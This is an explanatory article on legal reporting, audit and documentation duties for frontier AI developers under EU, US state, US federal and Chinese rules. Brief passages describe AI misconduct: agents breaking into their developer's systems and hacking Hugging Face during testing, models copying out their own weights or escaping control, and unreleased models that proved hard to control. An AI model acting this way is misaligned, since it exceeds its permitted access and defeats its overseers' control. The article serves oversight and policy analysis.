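# Reporting, auditing and documentation requirements for AI models before deployment and at general release

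## What the duties are and which models they cover

Reporting requirements for AI models are legal duties on the companies that train the largest ones. These companies must document what a model is for, which dangers they looked for and what they found, and must publish some of this information and give some to a government. Only a small number of firms are covered, including the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government dropped its compulsory scheme after about fifteen months, and its current scheme for reviewing new models is voluntary.

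One product launch can trigger duties under several of these regimes, on different days. Whether a company has any duties, and when they apply, depends on how much computing went into the model, the company's revenue and how each regime defines a release.

### From training to general release

The developer of a model is the company that trains it and is responsible for it, called the "provider" in EU law. Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network a vast quantity of text and other data and adjusts the network's numerical parameters, or weights, until it predicts that data well. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to a good score. The first legal deadline can fall during training. Under Article 52 of the EU's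 AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes a set amount of training computation, or once the developer knows that it will.

A developer's own staff often use a model, typically for code and research, well before any outsider has it. In all three states, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months unless they have arranged another schedule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk, in wording that reappears almost unchanged in the other two laws, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon,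 a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

Outside testers from a government institute, a security firm or a nonprofit may get access at about the same time. In the states, this access triggers no public report. Many developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to bringing in independent evaluators for most new models of the highest class. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a handbook for laboratory staff, gives the recommended minimum as twenty business days of access before release.

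Many developers then run a limited preview for selected customers and open the model to everyone some weeks later, which is the general release. The main public document required in the states, the transparency report, is due by the time of deployment, and a preview can already count as deployment. In the EU, the developer must also submit a separate Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, at about the time of release.

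Developers must issue a new report if they make a large enough change to a model after release. They must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Large developers must also have a safety framework (called a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes), a standing document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk across all their models. They must publish it, review it at least once a year, and post any material change with reasons within 30 days.

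### Documentation, reporting, evaluation and audit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company's network unaided. Its engineers build a mock network, have the model attack it forty times and count three successes. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The engineers then record which version they ran, with what tools and safeguards, and keep the logs. These records are documentation, which the developer might never share with anyone outside. Reporting means passing some of the documentation on, by a deadline, to a recipient named in the law, for example through a paragraph in the public transparency report or a summary to a state office.

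An audit examines the company more than the model. An independent firm reads the safety framework, finds a promise to run such tests with the safeguards switched off, checks the logs, and gives an opinion on whether the company kept the promise. If the firm had used the model to attack the mock network itself, that would have been an external evaluation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a good guide to what "audit" ordinarily means. Its auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted material, and describes whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and how well its internal controls work.

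A company can do well at one of these duties and badly at another. For example, it can carefully document a weak test, or pass an audit by strictly following a weak framework.

### How the duties arose

Researchers proposed standard documents for AI before laws required them. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which whoever assembled a data set would record where the data came from and what it was fit for. Soon after, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short statement of a trained model's intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. Companies adopted model cards voluntarily, and the cards grew longer. The system card, which developed from the model card, can run to hundreds of pages on one model, with long chapters on dangerous abilities.

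Reporting became mandatory in October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report to the Department of Commerce on their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but the state laws later adopted the same threshold.

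In the EU, the AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Developers can meet those duties by following the steps in the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties also bind developers who do not sign. Kodama and Chen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies, and under the Commission's guidelines it may face more requests for information.

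California came next, in September 2025, with the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators explained in the bill's findings that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and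 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July.

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, but states are still preparing to enforce their own laws. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November 2026, and that the state has opened a register that large developers must join by 1 January. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), note that if a binding federal framework is ever adopted, developers might be able to satisfy Illinois law by complying with it.

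Published summaries disagree about when the two newer state laws begin. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists New York's as entering into force on 19 March 2026 "with grace period". That date comes from the act as first signed, which was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law on 19 December. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the ninety days with 1 January 2027. Hochul signed it on 27 March, so the older text seems to have been formally in force for eight days. The date to plan by is 1 January 2027, because the state's online code, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), now carries the note "Effective January 1, 2027".

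Illinois's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and annual audit requirements start a year later. Transparency reports and incident reports are due from 2027, because the provisions on them set no start date of their own. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) likewise puts most provisions in 2027 and only the framework and audits later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, could be read as putting both kinds of report in 2028, because one sentence opens with that date and then lists them with the framework. From 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarize risk assessments made under its safety framework, even though Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. This gap is probably only formal, since any company of that size should already have a framework under California's law.

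| Regime | Binding or voluntary | In force | Who receives the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Binding | October 2023 to January 2025 | Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Binding | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | AI Office; companies that build on the model; the public, for a summary of training data |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary to sign | August 2025 | AI Office |
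| California, SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 | The public; Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027 | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Binding | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | The public; Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
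| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | June 2026 | Federal government |

### Which models and developers the laws cover

The three states define a frontier model in the same way, as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would need nearly four months to perform 10^26 operations.

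A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, if it has used or "intends to use" that much computing. The law can therefore apply before the training run reaches that amount. Every frontier developer must produce a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. These duties include the safety framework, the published summaries of risk assessments and the quarterly summaries on internal use. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, so a small laboratory controlled by a very large company is a large developer from its first frontier model. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating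 a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names their owners and their contacts for the authorities. New York's act covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, except for academic research at accredited colleges and universities there.

EU law covers a wider category, general-purpose AI models, which show significant generality and are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", whatever their size. Developers of these models must prepare technical documentation. The duties that resemble the states' apply to models with systemic risk. EU law presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model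 below the threshold as having systemic risk. Revenue is not a criterion. The risks covered also differ slightly. Signatories of the Code must assess harmful manipulation, which is missing from the states' lists, while the states include crimes such as theft and extortion that a model commits without human oversight.

An invented case shows how the counting works. A developer spends 8×10^25 operations on pretraining. That is eight tenths of the state threshold, and a company that stopped there would have no frontier model. It goes on to spend 3×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. Under California's definition the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so the sum is

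8×10^25 + 3×10^25 = 11×10^25 = 1.1×10^26,

and the model is over the line. It crossed two thirds of the way through the reinforcement learning. If the company had planned both stages from the outset, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining. With revenue of $200 million it would owe the basic duties, and with $600 million all of them. In the EU the same model passed 10^25 operations an eighth of the way through pretraining. The two weeks for notifying the Commission would have started earlier still, as soon as the company knew that the run would go that far.

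The rule on later training matters because developers now put a good deal of their computing into reinforcement learning. A law that counted only pretraining would miss models like this one. The rule also counts the base model's total computing toward every later version built on it.

Suppose a second company takes the pretrained model, with its 8×10^25 operations, and adds the 3×10^25 itself. The result looks like a frontier model, since the original run counts. But California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the second company has used less than a third of the threshold. It is probably not a frontier developer, though the wording is open to dispute. When a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, the recitals of the EU's AI Act count the computing used to generate that data, but the state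 definitions do not mention it.

Computing may not be the right thing to measure. A developer can work it out in advance from its own budget, but it is a crude measure of danger. The California Legislature acknowledged this in its findings, noting that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Outsiders also cannot easily check a figure kept in the developer's own records. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. These two aims conflict somewhat, because a threshold based on measured abilities would be easier for outsiders to test, but a developer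 could not know the result until the model existed.

### "Deploy" and "placing on the market"

The states require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model. In California, to deploy is to "make a frontier model available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or build into other software. Providing access does not count as deployment if its primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. New York has the same rule. Illinois adds "researching" to the exception, so giving a university group access to study a model for its own scientific ends is clearly not deployment there. This is less clear in California and New York.

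Placing a model on the market triggers the EU's duties. Article 3 of the AI Act defines this as the "first making available" of a model on the Union market, and defines making available as supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The supply must therefore be commercial and reach the Union, and it counts only the first time for a given model. California's definition has no commercial test, and its report is due again whenever the developer deploys a substantially modified version. The two laws treat testing similarly, since the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market.

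In February, the developer of the 1.1×10^26 model in the earlier example gives an outside laboratory access to look for dangerous abilities. On 1 March it opens a preview to twelve American companies, which start using the model in their daily business. It releases the model generally in the United States on 1 April and in Europe on 1 May. The laboratory's access counts as evaluation and triggers no duties in California. The preview counts as deployment, whatever the developer calls it, because the companies have the model for use. The transparency report is therefore due by 1 March, a month before the public can try the model. If the companies had been given access mainly to find faults, the report would not have been due until 1 April. The developer makes the initial judgment about primary purpose. In the EU, the model reaches the market on 1 May.

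## Reports and tests given to governments before release

The developer in that example must prepare two documents for the EU by 1 May. The first is a technical file, which it hands over only if an authority requests it. The second is the Model Report, which developers that have signed the Code of Practice send to the AI Office without being asked. No American law requires developers to send a government a comparable report on a particular model before releasing it. The US federal government tests some models before release, by agreement with their developers, and a bill in Congress would let it halt a model in an emergency. China requires developers to file with a regulator before they launch a chatbot to the public.

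### The EU technical file

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the file must cover the training and testing process and the results of evaluations. The developer must keep it up to date "for the purpose of providing it, upon request" to the AI Office and national authorities. Developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

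The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it, the computing power used, and the known or estimated energy consumption. For a model with systemic risk, the developer also describes in detail its evaluations and, where applicable, its adversarial testing, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses.

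*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that signatories can use. Boxes beside each item show who may see it: the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. If a model has 230 billion parameters, the AI Office can obtain the figure 2.3×10^11, while the other two groups learn only that it lies between 100 and 500 billion. The form recommends 20 words on the architecture and 100 on the design.

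An authority that wants items from the form must state its legal basis and purpose, and may request only what is strictly necessary for its task at that time. The developer gives companies building on the model the items meant for them without being asked, and answers their further questions within 14 days. It keeps old versions of the file until ten years after the model reached the market.

This arrangement is more useful for investigating accidents than for warning of them. After an accident, the AI Office can obtain a dated record of how the developer built and tested the model. Before release, the office would have to know what to ask for, and it may not know that the model exists.

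### The Model Report

For models with systemic risk, the Code fills that gap with deadlines that begin during training. Its safety chapter, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes in full, gives a developer four weeks to confirm its safety framework after notifying the Commission that a model will pass the computing threshold. Confirming the framework means getting it through the company's own approval process. Since the notification is due within two weeks, the framework is due at most six weeks after the developer learns that the training run will be large enough. It must also be in place two weeks before the model reaches the market, which is 17 April in the example. The developer must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

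The Code recommends 20 business days for most evaluations, including the time to design them and analyze the results. It also commits developers to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer with no evaluator lined up should therefore allow 40 business days, or eight weeks, for the call and the evaluations. For a release on 1 May, the call would have to go out by about 6 March.

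The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, and a signatory may go ahead only if it judges that they are. This decision does not need the AI Office's approval. The developer's framework must divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin in case the model is more capable than the tests showed or users find a way around the safeguards.

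The Model Report explains that decision and the evidence for it:

| Part of the report | What the developer must provide | Needed in an interim report? |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Architecture, abilities and tendencies; training method and data; versions on offer; past and expected uses; the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its standing instructions | No |
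| Reasons for judging the risk acceptable | A detailed justification with safety margins; foreseeable conditions that would undo it; how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it | Yes |
| Risk analysis | How the developer identified and modeled each risk; estimates of probability and severity; the risk with and without safeguards | No |
| Evaluation results | All relevant results; how the tests worked and how the developer scored them; comparison with human performance where applicable; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | No |
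| Safeguards | Safety measures and their limitations; the attackers that security is meant to stop, and how | No |
| Plans | Techniques for developing the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ | No |
| External assessment | Available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers; why the developer chose these evaluators, or why it had none | No |
| Changes to the wider risk | Developments that affect how risks should be assessed, such as a new way to improve models or reasoning that people find harder to read | Yes |

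The random samples let the AI Office check a result for itself. If a model scored badly on a test of weapons knowledge, the samples may show whether it lacked the knowledge or merely refused to answer. But five samples can easily miss a problem. If a software fault spoiled one run in ten, the chance that five random samples would all miss it would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. With thirty samples, the chance would fall to about 4%. The Code lets the AI Office request more samples, which would be wise for any evaluation that the developer's case depends on.

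The report is due by the time the model reaches the market. The developer may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. In the example, the full report could arrive around 22 May. The model would then be on sale for three weeks while the AI Office had the developer's argument but not most of the test results supporting it. The Code allows no further extension and sets no penalty of its own for missing the extended deadline. A late signatory has broken its commitment and may have to defend itself under the Act, which allows fines. The model can stay on sale unless the Commission acts. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

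Signatories may not redact the copy for the AI Office unless national security laws require it. For example, if a US agency tests an American company's model and classifies the findings, the company might have to leave them out of the AI Office's copy.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if developers adopt it widely. However, according to the Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

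### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Developers give it access by agreement. Under early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

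President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave security agencies the leading role. It required agencies to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order covers only cyber abilities, so it might not apply to a model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

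The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things. It can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license or permit.

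The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from public release as some press accounts describe. For example, a developer might give the government a model on 1 March, give banks and power companies access on 31 March, and release it to the public in May. The 30 days are a maximum, and there is no minimum, so two days of access would fit the wording. In this example, the banks' early access would probably count as deployment in California, so the public transparency report would be due by 31 March.

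The framework was due on 1 August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August, and that only companies choosing to take part would learn the details. It was unclear whether the draft was final. The framework's outline is public because the order set it, but the threshold for a covered model is not, nor are the rules for when the review period starts, how it can be extended and what happens when it ends. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that roughly 100 organizations had early access, with no published criteria for joining them.

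De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, also wrote that days after the signing the administration "reportedly" directed CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, outsiders have lost the only federal source that had published test results on named models, such as China's DeepSeek, which CAISI evaluated in 2025.

The scheme may not be fully voluntary in practice. Forlini reported that in June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before the models returned. De Mooy put the shutdown at nineteen days. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a two-week restricted rollout before its general release in July. De Mooy suggests that laboratories probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying.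 That seems plausible, since a developer that had just seen a competitor lose its main products would hesitate to decline an optional review.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would write federal oversight of advanced AI into law. Four colleagues from both parties joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

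The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but classifies developers by AI development spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. A "very large" one has had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Counting spending extends the bill to laboratories with rich investors but few customers. For example, a company with $100 million in annual revenue that had spent $3 billion on models would be a large developer under the bill, but not under the state laws, which require revenue above $500 million.

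The bill has no general requirement that the government test a model or read about it before release. As in the states, a developer would publish a transparency report before or at deployment. If it deployed a model confidentially for security reasons, it could postpone publication by sending the report to the Commerce Department instead. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the department. The organization would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

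The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the department serves it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time. A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis.

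Suppose the department serves a provisional order on 1 June. The developer has until 11 June to apply for a hearing, at which the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. If the developer applies on the last day, the decision is due by 11 July. The provisional order lapses on 16 July at the latest, 45 days after service, so the Secretary must issue a final order by then to keep the model suspended. A final order issued that day lasts 90 days, until 14 October, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. The developer can apply at any point to have the order removed and must get an answer within 14 days.

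Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, so in this example a mistaken suspension could last more than six weeks before a judge saw it. The federal district court in Washington could set the final order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The suspension would continue during the lawsuit unless the court decided otherwise. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

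Another clause would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Had this been law in June 2026, it might have prevented the administration from using export controls against Anthropic's models, although the administration could have argued that it was acting on some other ground. The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. That would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

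Congress has not made such reviews mandatory. Senators blocked a bill to require them on 29 September 2026, the day companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI has proposed a compromise in which federal testing would be mandatory but the government could not block a release.

### Filing before launch in China

In China, companies must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a generative AI service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". In practice, this includes any chatbot open to the general public. The requirement comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The measures have no computing threshold and do not apply to a company that develops or uses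 a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

The assessment mainly tests content. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the method in technical document TC260-003 in February 2024. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

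The company applies through the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests on the model before the national office decides. The regulator calls this a filing, but it works much like a license, because a company cannot safely open a chatbot to the public until it has a filing number to display. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 generative AI services that had completed the process.

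China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of services before launch when the criteria are fixed and the tests require few resources. It is weaker evidence that governments can review models for catastrophic risk. Reviewers can estimate how often a chatbot produces forbidden text from a sample of a thousand answers, but testing whether a model could run a cyberattack unaided takes specialists, realistic targets and much more time, and there is no agreed pass mark.

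### Whether a government should be able to stop a release

A government can benefit greatly from early access even without the power to block a release. If the NSA learns a month ahead that a model finds software flaws faster than earlier models, agencies and hospitals can start repairing their systems before attackers have the same tool. The power to block might even make the evidence worse. The Model Report is most useful where it is candid about the limits of safeguards and the conditions that would invalidate the developer's reasoning. A company that could lose its launch over those passages would have its lawyers write them, and might avoid the tests most likely to produce bad news. Officials would also have an incentive to delay releases, because they will be blamed for allowing a harmful model, while few people will notice the benefits lost when a useful one comes out six months late.

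One argument for letting governments block a release is that some developers may not cooperate with a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Competition makes this worse, because a company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to one that does not. Another argument is that some releases cannot be undone. A power that operates only after release, such as the Commission's power to order a recall, may work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it is close to useless once the developer has published the weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

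The strongest case for blocking a release therefore applies only to models with dangerous abilities whose weights are about to be published. Neither American approach handles these models well. The June order gives the government evidence in advance, if the developer agrees, but no power to act on it. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary that power, but verifiers would monitor only very large developers before release. If a smaller company's model were dangerous, the department might first learn of it from the transparency report, published the same day as the weights. OpenAI's proposal would provide the missing evidence but not the power to act on it. Combining mandatory testing with the bill's emergency orders would provide both, but it would also give the government much more influence over every launch.

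In June, the government used export controls to stop a release, and the affected company had no published standard to appeal to. This gives opponents of a power to block releases a good argument. But it also weakens the claim that leaving such a power out of AI law keeps the government from blocking releases, since the government already has other tools. An explicit power with time limits, hearings and judicial review could leave developers better protected than they are now.

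De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, but argues that secrecy makes decisions harder to appeal, because a developer "cannot meaningfully challenge a determination it does not understand". In export control, the government has long published its thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants the same for AI, along with written reasons, appeals to a different authority, and annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result. De Mooy would also let a developer release its model if the review ran out of time, unless the government invoked a specific legal power. This rule would stop reviews from dragging on, but a developer could exploit it by answering questions slowly, so it would need a way to pause the time limit.

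By these standards the FRONTIER Act does much better than the August framework. Its computing threshold is public, its orders expire, and the developer sees the evidence. It does less well on appeal, because the department that issues an order also conducts the hearing, and on publicity, because the Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and notify Congress of every order within three days. The bill would give the right to a hearing only to the developer, and not to customers such as the banks, universities and health systems that had built on Anthropic's models and lost them without warning in June.

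## Reports on models used inside the company before release

A power to block releases would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, and a report due at release comes too late for one that staff have already used for weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes both dates from Anthropic's publications. Giving partners the model to use probably counts as deployment under California law, so the transparency report would have been due in April.

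Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from general release because of the damage it could do, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported that in an internal test on about a thousand open-source projects, the model took full control of ten fully patched targets, which the company's previous model, Opus 4.6, had done only once. A model used internally may also have access that no customer would get, such as to training systems, security controls and the weights of other models. Staff sometimes run "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters.

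Unreleased models have already harmed an outside company. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's internal systems and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Other models may never reach the public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than its Mythos models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the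 internal debates told Mills about models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and about a debate over keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how large the gap between unreleased and public models is. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

If companies keep their strongest models in-house, duties triggered by release will cover only the weaker ones. One option Mills describes is to give outsiders access through products for science or business. A customer who types questions into such a product is probably using the model, which would make it deployment under California law, but one who buys only a finished result, such as a proof or a drug candidate, probably isn't using it.

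### What the states and the EU require

In California, developers send the quarterly summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The office must provide a confidential channel for submitting the summaries and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, as in New York and Illinois.

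The duty to assess risks from internal use comes from the developer's own safety framework, not from the rule on summaries. The framework must describe how the developer manages those risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The developer must then follow what it wrote. If it promised an assessment before every new model goes into wide use, the state will get a summary of each, but if it promised only one a year, three of the four quarterly summaries may contain nothing new.

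New York's rule is nearly identical, except that the Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than every three months, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes. The department's AI office may also share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's act expressly allows officials to forward certain documents, including incident reports, to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it gives no such permission for summaries on internal use.

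Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, the developer chooses the schedule for the summaries, notifies both the state emergency agency and the attorney general, and updates them where appropriate. The clause ends "agreed upon by the Agency", which could mean that the agency must approve the schedule, or only the updates. Like the Illinois clause on transparency reports, this one has no start date of its own, so the summaries should be due from 2027.

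The EU has no equivalent periodic report. The AI Act does not specify whether its duty to assess systemic risk extends to internal use, though Delaney and colleagues read the Code of Practice as arguably covering it. The Code defines "use" to include use by the developer itself, and it treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. It also requires protection against insider threats, including a model that copies out its own weights. The Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model so far, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due when a model reaches the market, so it would have come after the six weeks in question for Mythos Preview and would never be due for a model like Model 2.

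### A common standard for the contents

None of these rules specifies in much detail what a summary should contain. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a single standard that would satisfy all of them and go beyond the legal minimum. The developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It would cover the risk that the model does harm on its own initiative and the risk that an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with it.

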